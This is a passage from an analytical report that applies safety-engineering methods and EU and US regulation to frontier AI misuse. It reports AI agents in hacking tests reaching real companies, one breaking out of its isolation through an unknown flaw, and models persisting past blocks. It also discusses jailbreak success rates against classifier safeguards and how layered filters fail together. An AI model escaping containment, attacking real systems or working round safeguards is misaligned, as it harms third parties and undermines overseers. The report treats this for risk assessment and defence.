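STPA does not estimate the likelihood of its scenarios. The table gives "the agent reaches real systems" the same weight as "the block lapses during a long run", though the first happened repeatedly and the second is hypothetical. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* defends leaving out likelihoods by arguing that expert judgement may be the best available guide when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. Carlucci and colleagues considered a quantitative model for loss of control but could not supply its inputs, because no catastrophic case has happened and tests of how models tend to behave are still immature.

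Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 scenario from the 2026 incidents, and that model took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These percentages allow a rough comparison between models, but an engineer could not use them as failure rates for a real test, because an AI auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and any model that concluded it was in a simulation was right.

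Even a measured rate can support opposite conclusions. When Anthropic replayed the research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If each further block of ten actions gave it a fresh and independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that it was still attacking after $k$ blocks would be

$$(1 - 0.055)^k$$

The chance that the attack is still going falls to about 50% after 12 blocks (120 actions) and to 5% after 53 blocks. But if the model's decisions are closely linked, so that a run that continues once tends to keep going, the attack could go on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

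The other gap is that STPA has no step for working out how an AI agent or an attacker would adapt after the operator adds a new safeguard. The analysis describes one control structure at a time. An analyst can still write deliberate acts into a loss scenario, and the published STPA example includes an AI agent that persuades a human auditor to approve suspicious work.

The agents in these incidents looked for ways round obstacles, though Anthropic found no sign that they were pursuing goals of their own. In a small number of replays, Anthropic added a safeguard that blocks dangerous actions, and Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying a simple variation of the same action. Anthropic thinks the safeguard would mostly have held. OpenAI's models got through their boundary by finding a previously unknown flaw in the isolation. An STPA table drawn up before that test could have listed an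 escape to the internet as a hazard, but it would not have shown how long the boundary could withstand an agent that kept looking for a way out.

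## Foreseeable misuse and dangerous capability in the EU AI Act

The companies that ran those hacking tests had not planned for a model that would reach a real business. How much a developer must foresee is partly a legal question, and the European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, takes two approaches to it. For "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the analysis starts from the product's intended use and how people might misuse it. For the most advanced general-purpose models, it starts from what the model can do.

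Both approaches use the same definition of risk. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the Act's definitions, gives it in almost the same words as Guide 51. The approaches differ in where a company has to look for the harm.

### Systems with an intended purpose

Under the Act, an AI product's intended purpose is the use that its provider (the company behind it) describes in the instructions, technical documents and advertising. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of a product "in a way that is not in accordance with its intended purpose", if such use "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems".

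Suppose a company sells software that ranks applications, intending it to help managers who will also read them. A busy manager who rejects every application below a certain score without reading it is misusing the software in a way the company should have expected. The Act's reference to interaction with other systems would cover a second program that automatically rejects the low-scoring applications.

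The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to identify the known and foreseeable risks of the intended use, then estimate and evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It next requires measures against the risks identified for the intended use but, oddly, does not mention misuse at this step. A provider could argue that it must evaluate the risk from the busy manager but need not reduce it, much as a team can conform to IEC 61508 after identifying sabotage and doing nothing more about it.

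A later paragraph counts against that argument because it requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as technically feasible, the risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", and paragraph 2 includes the step on misuse. Reading the Act as requiring providers to reduce misuse risks is also more sensible, since there is little point in making a company evaluate a risk it is free to ignore.

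Article 9 puts remedies in nearly the same order as Guide 51. The provider could first change the design so that no score appears until the manager has opened the application. It could then add control measures, such as an alert when someone rejects 200 people in a minute, and finally provide information and training. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. It also requires tests against "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. For this risk, the provider could run a trial and measure how often managers reject applications without reading them.

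Faults still matter in this half of the law. The Act's definition of a "safety component", which can make a system high-risk, includes any AI component whose "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger people or property. But the Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning" that leads to death or other grave harm, so an event can qualify even if nothing malfunctioned.

### Readily predictable behaviour

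The concept of foreseeable misuse is much older than the AI Act. The 1999 edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51 already covered it. In *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, KAN, a German body that works on occupational safety in standards, also identifies the concept in the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive. The current Guide 51 ties such misuse to "readily predictable human behaviour".

The AI Act's definition uses "reasonably foreseeable" where Guide 51 uses "readily predictable". The Act's wording sounds wider, because a company can foresee some behaviour that it could not readily predict. However, *Recital 65*, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the Act, uses Guide 51's phrase when it describes foreseeable misuse as use that people may reasonably expect to result from "readily predictable human behaviour", given the particular system's characteristics.

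ISO/IEC wrote Guide 51 with ordinary users in mind. Its notes mention children, elderly people and people with disabilities, and ISO/IEC ask standards writers to consider uses that are predictable from "the collective experience of the end user population". For example, if thousands of people have stood on kitchen chairs to change light bulbs, a chair maker can expect future customers to do the same. The notes don't mention people who intend harm, although the definition doesn't exclude them.

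ISO 21448, the standard for cars whose sensors or software may fall short without a fault, covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which it calls feature abuse. A draft reproduced by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, gives the example of a driver who uses a substitute hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel.

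The provisional 2019 edition defined feature abuse differently, as "intentional alteration to the system operation", according to Genorma, another catalogue. A driver who chooses to watch a film while the car steers does not alter the system's operation, so the 2019 wording would not obviously exclude that driver. The 2022 wording might, because the choice is deliberate and the car's instructions may clearly forbid it.

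The committee used the substitute hand as an example, so it evidently foresaw such behaviour and cannot have excluded it for being unpredictable. It seems instead to have decided that a carmaker is responsible for protecting drivers from their own lapses, but not for stopping every driver who tries to disable the protection.

### Models without an intended purpose

People can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so it is hard to specify an intended purpose and define misuse as a departure from it. For the most advanced of these models, the Act relies on the concept of systemic risk, which Article 3(65) defines as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, rights or society. It must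 also be able to spread at scale.

In the Act's definition of systemic risk, "reasonably foreseeable" describes harmful effects, whereas in its definition of misuse the phrase describes human behaviour. A provider therefore can't dismiss a weapons risk by arguing that no ordinary customer would ask for help with a weapon. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" more narrowly, for harm from the widespread use of AI, and put misuse in a separate category. Under the Act, an attack by a single group can be a systemic risk.

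High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the test is relative. Suppose a model released in 2027 can help a group make a chemical weapon. By 2030 it may be far behind the newest models and no longer have high-impact capabilities, but its help would be as accurate as before. The relative test is defensible, since an old model adds little if the group can get better help elsewhere. But an engineer keeping a hazard log would have no reason to delete the entry, because the model could still help make the weapon.

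In practice, regulators start from a threshold on training computation. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

#### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to meet the Act's binding duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's rules for models with systemic risk. The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the training threshold within a few years.

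The Code defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that might give rise to such risk, alone or together with other factors. That is close to the Guide 51 definition of a hazard, and it does not require a fault either. The Code sorts the sources into three groups, which correspond roughly to different parts of the older vocabulary:

| Source of risk | Examples from the Code | Closest idea in Guide 51 |
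|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, or what the model can do | Helping people acquire weapons, attacking computers, evading human oversight | Hazard |
| Propensities, or how the model tends to behave | Inventing facts, performing unreliably, disregarding the law | Part of the chance of a hazardous event |
| Affordances and context, or the circumstances of use | Access to tools, number of users, ease of removing guardrails, number and motivation of malicious actors | Exposure, and the strength of the guards |

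The last row includes the attackers, along with the number of users and how the company releases the model. The Code therefore has a place to record a person's intention, which the simpler division between a model's capability and propensity leaves out.

Companies that sign the Code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The entry on weapons includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", so it covers deliberate misuse. Recital 110 of the AI Act also lists "potential intentional misuse" among the risks that need attention.

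For each risk, the company writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using tiers that it must define in terms of the model's capabilities and may supplement with risk estimates. For weapons, capability tiers let a company act on test results when it has no reliable figure for the chance of an attack. The company must also leave a safety margin, because tests may underestimate the model's capabilities or someone may get round the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead.

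The Code also requires a report listing the topics on which the model should refuse instructions. This list provides the requirement that was missing when a model correctly answered a poisoner's chemistry question.

### What applies at the end of 2026

The two halves of the law are at different stages. The rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as reported in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

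It has few people to do this. Days before the powers took effect, the evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Code's chairs had supported a call for a safety unit of 100.

Most high-risk rules, including Article 9, do not yet apply. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that postponed the main deadline by sixteen months (Brinsa, 2026, *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*). Standalone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that some other deadlines fall in 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time.

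The Omnibus amendments left the definitions of foreseeable misuse and high-impact capabilities unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows. They also expanded the restrictions on harmful uses such as sexual deepfakes of people who have not consented, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. A ban of this kind applies directly to the harmful use, so no one has to decide whether that use was foreseeable.

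### A driver, a patient and a weapons group

If a car steers itself on the motorway but needs the driver to watch the road, a driver who has had nothing to do for an hour may fall asleep. The carmaker does not intend this but can easily predict it. The draft of ISO 21448 calls it "reasonably foreseeable indirect misuse", because the sleeping driver does not make the car behave dangerously but can't correct it if it does. Engineers can fit a camera that detects closed eyes, an alarm, and software that brings the car to a stop. These measures have a good chance of working because the driver doesn't want to defeat them.

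The AI Act would add little in this case. Cars are on a list of products that the Act leaves almost entirely to their own safety laws, so Article 9 does not apply to them directly.

A patient might ask a general-purpose chatbot how much of a medicine to take, and then take the dose it recommends. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, this may count as intended use. Where a supplier gives no information about a product's use, Guide 51 defines intended use by "generally understood patterns of usage", and people commonly ask chatbots about their health. If the terms of use say that the chatbot is not for medical advice, asking it for a dose is misuse, but readily predictable misuse.

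Under the AI Act, that line in the terms of use could have a larger effect. Whether a system is high-risk depends heavily on its intended purpose, so a chatbot that its provider does not offer for medical use may fall outside Article 9. The provider would then have no duty under that article to evaluate medical misuse, even if the misuse was predictable.

The rules on systemic risk may not cover the patient either. They list the relevant propensities, such as inventing facts and performing unreliably, and even a small error rate can cause serious harm when a model is widely used. If people ask a chatbot 50 million questions about doses a year and one answer in 100,000 leads to a serious injury, 500 people are injured each year. But older and weaker models probably make more of these mistakes, so the risk is hardly specific to the most advanced capabilities. The patient would have to rely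 on consumer protection and product safety laws, which the Act leaves in place.

A group seeking a chemical weapon, by contrast, knows what the developer forbids and disguises its questions to get round the safeguards. If we apply the concepts of ISO 21448 to the model, this is feature abuse and is not analysed further, whereas the Code requires a signatory to analyse it. It remains unclear whether the group's behaviour is also "reasonably foreseeable misuse", the only kind of misuse that Article 9 and many product safety standards mention.

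### The case for calling the group foreseeable

Nobody can say which customer will ask for help with a weapon, but a company with enough customers can expect that one of them will. If each of $N$ users has an independent chance $p$ of trying in a given year, the chance that at least one tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^N \approx 1 - e^{-pN}$$

If $p$ is one in 100 million, a company with a billion users should expect about ten attempts a year, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. For a company with 10,000 users, that chance is one in 10,000. The value of $p$ is invented, and an attempt falls far short of a successful attack, but the formula shows how the same behaviour can be foreseeable for one provider and a remote possibility for another.

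The Code also requires developers to test a model with at least as much skill at drawing out its abilities as the misusers in their scenarios would have. Developers must also decide which attackers their security should withstand. One type the Code describes in detail is a team comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to a million euros for the operation. A company that has prepared for such a team would struggle to argue afterwards that nobody could have foreseen an attack by one.

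The wording of Article 3(13) also supports this reading, because it has no exception for deliberate acts, whereas the committee behind ISO 21448 thought it necessary to write one. appliedAI Institute's *Risk Management System*, a guide for engineers, reads Article 9 as requiring an assessment of use outside the intended purpose, "for example by a malicious actor". The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* counts malicious use among the critical risks that the Act must cover adequately if other countries are to copy it.

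### The case against

Other standards suggest that "foreseeable misuse" was not meant to include attackers. The second edition of IEC 61508 lists malevolent action separately from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which would be unnecessary if one included the other. Medical device standards make a similar distinction. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, they define foreseeable misuse almost exactly as Guide 51 does but classify sabotage as "abnormal use", together with gross negligence and intentional disregard of safety information. One of the institute's examples of abnormal use is a hospital technician who switches off a respirator's alarms because they are a distraction. The technician intends no harm, so the distinction depends on whether someone knowingly defeats a protection.

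In practice, the usual remedies for misuse address carelessness. A clearer screen or a warning helps the patient, who wants the right dose, but the weapons group will ignore a warning and may even learn from it. A label warning cleaners that two chemicals react to form a poisonous gas is also useful to a poisoner. If a developer lists the group as a foreseeable misuse and applies the standard remedies, the assessed risk may fall even though the group is just as likely to succeed.

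This objection is strong against warnings but weaker against other remedies. A model that never learned the dangerous chemistry cannot explain it to anyone, whatever they intend. Guards can also work against people who want to defeat them. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes would detect the driver with the substitute hand as well as the one who dozed off. But engineers have to test such a guard against people trying to get past it. The Code requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives jailbreaking as an example, while Article 9 has no comparable phrase.

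There is therefore a persuasive case that a developer must consider malicious users, though the opposing case is persuasive about what the developer should do next. IEC 61508 accommodates both points by including malevolent action in the same hazard analysis as foreseeable misuse but naming it separately. A developer could do the same, which would give them a reason to check whether each safeguard still works against someone trying to get around it.

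### American guidance on misuse

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance devoted to misuse. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) concerns general-purpose models that people can use for good or harm. NIST describes it as voluntary advice on how developers can find, measure and reduce dangers to the public and to national security at every stage of a model's life. Because the guidance focuses on misuse, the weapons group is a central case, and a developer does not need to fit it into a definition that ISO and IEC wrote with children and elderly people in mind.

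NIST's AI Safety Institute released the current version of the guide, the second public draft, in January 2025. It reflects comments from more than 70 experts on the first draft of July 2024 and adds an appendix on ways to evaluate models. Comments on the second draft closed in March 2025. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still calls the guide a draft in an update labelled March 2026. An American developer can use the guide to plan for the weapons group but faces no fine for ignoring it, whereas a provider can be fined for breaking the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

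## Safeguards against weapons misuse treated as a safety function

A developer who expects a weapons group to try its model has to keep the group from getting the model's knowledge, usually with a safeguard such as refusal training or a filter on the model's answers. Most users never notice the safeguard, and it matters only when somebody asks for help with a weapon. The vents on the chemical reactor are similar, since they may stay shut for years and then have to open. An engineer could therefore treat the safeguard as a safety function and calculate how often it fails on demand.

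### A reactor's vents and a model's filters

| Term | Chemical reactor | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The energy stored in the chemicals | The ability to help someone make a weapon |
| Demand | A runaway reaction | A harmful request |
| Safety function | Sensor, controller and vents | The safeguard |
| Dangerous failure | The vents stay shut during a runaway | A jailbreak gets a harmful answer |
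| Spurious trip | The vents open when nothing is wrong | The model refuses a harmless request |
| Probability of failure on demand | The share of runaways the vents miss | The share of harmful requests the safeguard misses |

This translation records the capability as the hazard, which an analysis that starts from faults would leave out. It also gives engineers a failure to search for.

Refusal training fits the table worst because it changes the same network that holds the dangerous knowledge. A filter that runs as a separate program is more like the reactor's vents, which work independently of the control system.

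### How a classifier safeguard works

The best-documented filters of this kind are Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design. A classifier is an AI model that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. Its developers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model it protects may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with buying restricted chemicals.

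A language model without safety training then writes many example requests and answers, some allowed and some prohibited. Software translates, rewords and disguises the examples to make them more varied, and the developers train the classifiers on them. If the developers later discover a new danger, they can add it to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

One classifier checks the user's request. Another scores the answer as the model writes it and cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold. The threshold works like the temperature at which the reactor's vents open. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful answers but also more harmless ones.

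Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to 15,000 dollars for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful questions in a subject. The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get ten forbidden questions answered, but nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One person seemed to have succeeded, but the cause was a programming error that let a little more text through after the classifier had flagged the answer. This is similar to a reactor fault in which the sensor works but the valve closes late.

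That early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

A miss rate just under 5% would fall in SIL 1, the weakest IEC 61508 band. But that rate was measured on one collection of jailbreaks, and an attacker has no reason to choose from that collection at random.

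### Later versions

Skilled testers later got past this generation of classifiers. In response, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used one classifier to judge each answer together with the request that led to it. This worked better but used 50% more compute.

To reduce compute, the developers put a lightweight classifier in front of an accurate one. The lightweight classifier checks everything and sends whatever looks suspicious to the accurate one. Since a flag at this stage leads only to a second check, the developers can make the first classifier very sensitive without annoying users.

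The final version replaces the low-compute classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activity. The model has already computed that activity, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier, and the system then blocked or allowed that traffic based on a weighted average of the two scores.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts by testers | Jailbreaks per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative cost |
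|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer judged together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then accurate one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Here "high-risk" means an attack got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and none of them got all eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

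The newer safeguards clearly need less computation, but it is less certain that they are more robust. Testers found 14 high-risk jailbreaks in the oldest and newest systems combined. If the two systems had been equally easy to break, there would still have been about a 15% chance of finding at most one of the 14 in the newest, because testers attacked it less. The results also depend on who does the testing. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

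A jailbreak can also succeed only partly. Two that Cunningham and colleagues examined cut a model's accuracy on hard science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%, so an attacker would have got noticeably worse advice. Functional safety can represent partial failure, such as vents that open but are too narrow. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, so far only for cyberattacks. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that unlocks only what other tools already offer would score zero, even though the safeguard has failed completely.

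### The cost of refusing harmless requests

A filter that blocks everything never fails on demand, so the probability of failure cannot be the only target. With a refusal rate of 0.05%, the newest classifiers would refuse 500 out of a million requests, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

Anthropic accepted a far greater loss of usefulness when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that blocked questions go to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Engineers would call this a safe state, and it is less disruptive than a refusal because the user still gets an answer. In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the classifier,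 so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

Anthropic deliberately sets the boundary to catch some requests that are very probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. The reactor's designers also leave a margin by setting the vents to open well before the vessel would burst. Opening the vents unnecessarily wastes a batch of product, while blocking a harmless request can delay work on a vaccine, because making a vaccine sometimes involves growing the dangerous pathogen it protects against.

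### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

None of these results shows whether a protected model is safe enough to release. Developers can address that question with a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), borrowing from a British defence standard, defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use. A developer can argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to help with a weapon. Once the model can help, the developer has to base the argument on the safeguards.

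*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) argues that an imaginary developer's protected model adds less than some threshold of expected harm. The attackers it considers work alone, with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It counts only attempts that last more than two weeks.

The developer first asks weapons experts for a representative set of harmful requests. Skilled testers, paid for performance, then try to get the protected model to answer these requests. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent getting past the safeguards.

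The developer handles account bans separately, because a banned tester would stop finding jailbreaks. It leaves the testers' accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds time to their totals. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that the team cannot try.

The next step turns hours into risk. Suppose attackers make $a$ attempts a year and each success does damage $D$. Let $f(t)$ describe how attackers vary in the time they are willing to spend, and let $p(t)$ be the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$. The expected damage per year is

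$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

The developer calculates $R$ for a world without the model and again for a world with the protected model. The difference is the risk the model adds.

Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. An attacker who makes $Q$ requests a day needs $r/Q$ days to make $r$ requests of an unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another $E(r)$ days, then

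$$p_{\text{protected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unprotected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

In words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later, and some attackers will have given up by then.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project takes 60 requests at two a day, and an attacker who gets all the answers has a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards this takes 30 days, and 40% of attackers would persist that long. Getting past the safeguards adds 90 days, and 5% would persist for the full 120 days. The chance that an attempt succeeds falls from 4% to 0.5%. If 0.2% of attempts would have succeeded without any AI, the safeguards cut the model's contribution from 3.8 percentage points to 0.3.

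Testing continues after release because a jailbreak may appear at any time. Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers still had weeks or months of work to do. A developer who kept a promise to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would act in time.

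#### How far the argument can be trusted

Measuring effort works better than counting failures when the threat is an adversary. A tester who finds a reusable jailbreak gets many answers in quick succession, and the curve shows this. Each safeguard also counts in the calculation only for the time it adds to an attack, so a filter that looks impressive but takes ten minutes to bypass adds almost nothing.

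The inputs are much weaker evidence than a valve's failure record. Experts have to supply $a$, $D$ and $f(t)$ by judgement, and the frequency of attempted attacks is so hard to estimate that it needs a case of its own. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also say this kind of argument is difficult to make when a few answers are enough to cause great harm, or when an attacker could act within days.

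Their simulation assumes that a newly public jailbreak does not change how many people attempt misuse. That seems optimistic, since an easy method could well tempt people who would not have searched for one.

A safety case restricted to novices would not cover trained scientists, even if every number in it were right. A trained scientist needs fewer answers than a novice and is better at judging which of them are wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases of scientists who had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons, according to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*.

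### Three thousand tries

The simpler reading, in which the safeguard has a fixed probability of failure on demand, is a poor fit for a determined attacker. Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in 1,000. That is slightly better than the reactor's protection, which failed on average in 1.75 of every 1,000 runaways. An attacker who tries once will almost certainly get nothing.

But nothing obliges an attacker to stop at one. If each try has an independent chance of 0.001, the chance that at least one of $n$ tries succeeds is

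$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

For 3,000 tries this comes to about 95%. The reactor was expected to have one runaway every ten years, so it would take 30,000 years to reach 3,000 demands. Someone with a simple program could make that many tries in an afternoon if nothing slowed the program down.

Switching to the hourly target that IEC 61508 sets for functions in frequent use, as an engineer might suggest, does not help much. The attacker still decides how many demands there will be, and may send more of them because the filter is good.

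Assuming independence can make the estimate too high or too low. Three thousand small variations on a request that the filter recognises may all fail for the same reason, in which case the true chance that at least one succeeds would be far below 95%. But attackers learn from refusals, so their three-thousandth attempt may be much cleverer than their first.

### One jailbreak, many answers

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic expects that a non-expert pursuing a weapons project would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. If the filter's misses were independent, this would protect the public well, because an attacker who needed 50 answers would have to make about 1,000 tries for each, or about 50,000 in all.

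A reusable jailbreak removes that protection. Finding it takes about 1,000 tries, but each of the remaining 49 answers might then take only one, for a total of about 1,050 tries instead of 50,000. The filter's probability of failure rises from 0.001 to nearly 1 after the discovery, at least for this attacker.

Under IEC 61508, a jailbreak would count as a systematic failure, like a reactor's shutdown temperature entered in the wrong units, rather than a random one. Every copy of the classifier has the same weakness, and anyone who learns the method can exploit it. It is therefore wrong to describe jailbreaks with a fixed probability of failure, as one would a worn relay.

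Paid testers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's newest classifiers. At that rate, an attacker with 3,000 tries has a 1.5% chance of finding one. If 100 attackers have 2,000 tries each, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 64%, and if that person publishes the jailbreak, all 100 can use it. Real attackers are probably less skilled than paid testers, so the true chances may be lower, but the developer still has to worry about the luckiest or most skilled attacker.

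Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks that leave the model's abilities intact because it assumes that an attacker would need the model's help over months of work. It concedes in its report that this assumption may be wrong. If one session were enough to produce a complete plan, a jailbreak that worked for an hour would be dangerous too, and Anthropic has less confidence in its safeguards for that case.

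### Layers that fail together

Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. Sharma and colleagues compare their classifiers to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice usually has solid cheese behind it. If three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and miss them independently, the share that gets through all three is

$$0.1^3 = 0.001$$

or 0.1%. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses come from a cause that all three layers share. A shared cause then lets through 1% of requests however many layers there are. The other 9% of misses in each layer are independent, so the total is

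$$0.01 + 0.09^3 \approx 0.0107$$

About 1.1% of harmful requests get through, over ten times as many as before. A fourth layer with the same weakness would lower this only to just over 1.0%. Reducing the weakness that the layers share would lower it far more.

Cunningham and colleagues have some evidence on how to do that. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the pair of classifiers used more compute. However, the probe and the classifiers learned from the same examples, so all of them may miss a dangerous subject that the constitution omits.

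A shared cause can also lie outside the classifiers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes one from Anthropic's August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. A software setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, often without a process that could stop even unsophisticated attackers.

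In IEC 61508 terms, someone had bypassed the safety function and disconnected the alarm that would have revealed the bypass. The classifiers' probability of failure on demand was 1 for a harmful request sent by this route, however well they had performed against testers. The gap was still open in February 2026, when Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from such weapons as "very low but not negligible".

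Anthropic later had an AI model search every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate testing.

Functional safety deals well with hidden failures of this kind by testing the whole chain at regular intervals. Once a week, a developer could send a harmless request that should trigger the classifier through every route to the model, and check that something blocks it each time. An annual test, like the reactor's, could have left this gap open for most of the eleven months.

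### Bans, monitoring and repair

The calculation with 3,000 tries leaves out what the developer does between tries. Each blocked request gives the developer information about the person who sent it, whereas a reactor cannot learn from a runaway reaction stopped by its vents.

Suppose the developer closes an account after 20 blocked requests. At a miss rate of 0.001, the attacker has a 2% chance of getting an answer before the ban. Making 3,000 tries would take about 150 accounts. If getting each new account through the identity checks took a day, the attacker would need five months instead of an afternoon.

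Wrongful refusals limit how strict a ban policy can be. If one request in a million is harmful and the filter wrongly refuses 0.05% of the others, there are about 500 wrongful refusals for every real attempt. Banning people after a single refusal would mostly punish innocent users, and biology students would be affected more than most. Clymer and colleagues therefore have their hypothetical developer temporarily suspend repeat offenders, then warn them, and finally ban them.

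Fixing reusable jailbreaks quickly is the best defence against them. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, experts judge that a novice can use at most three answers a day. An attacker who needs 50 answers therefore needs the jailbreak to keep working for 17 days. If the developer fixes it within a day of its first use, the attacker gets only about three usable answers.

Anthropic had to make a repair of this kind in June 2026, though to safeguards against cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model. By the end of the month, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible"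 to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it will presumably have to make more such repairs.

Developers can start repairing a safeguard only once they know about the jailbreak that defeats it. A jailbreak that works perfectly sets off no alarm, so developers need other ways to find it. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak and has had more than 100 people a month searching for them. It also hires companies to look for jailbreaks on sale in hidden parts of the internet.

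Developers can also discover misuse by searching conversations afterwards with slower, more thorough tools. Anthropic's February report de-emphasized this method because the company had not found the results useful enough to act on. Later events suggest that watching for misuse is worthwhile. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company blocked the scientists in the five biological cases.

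### How long experts take to break in

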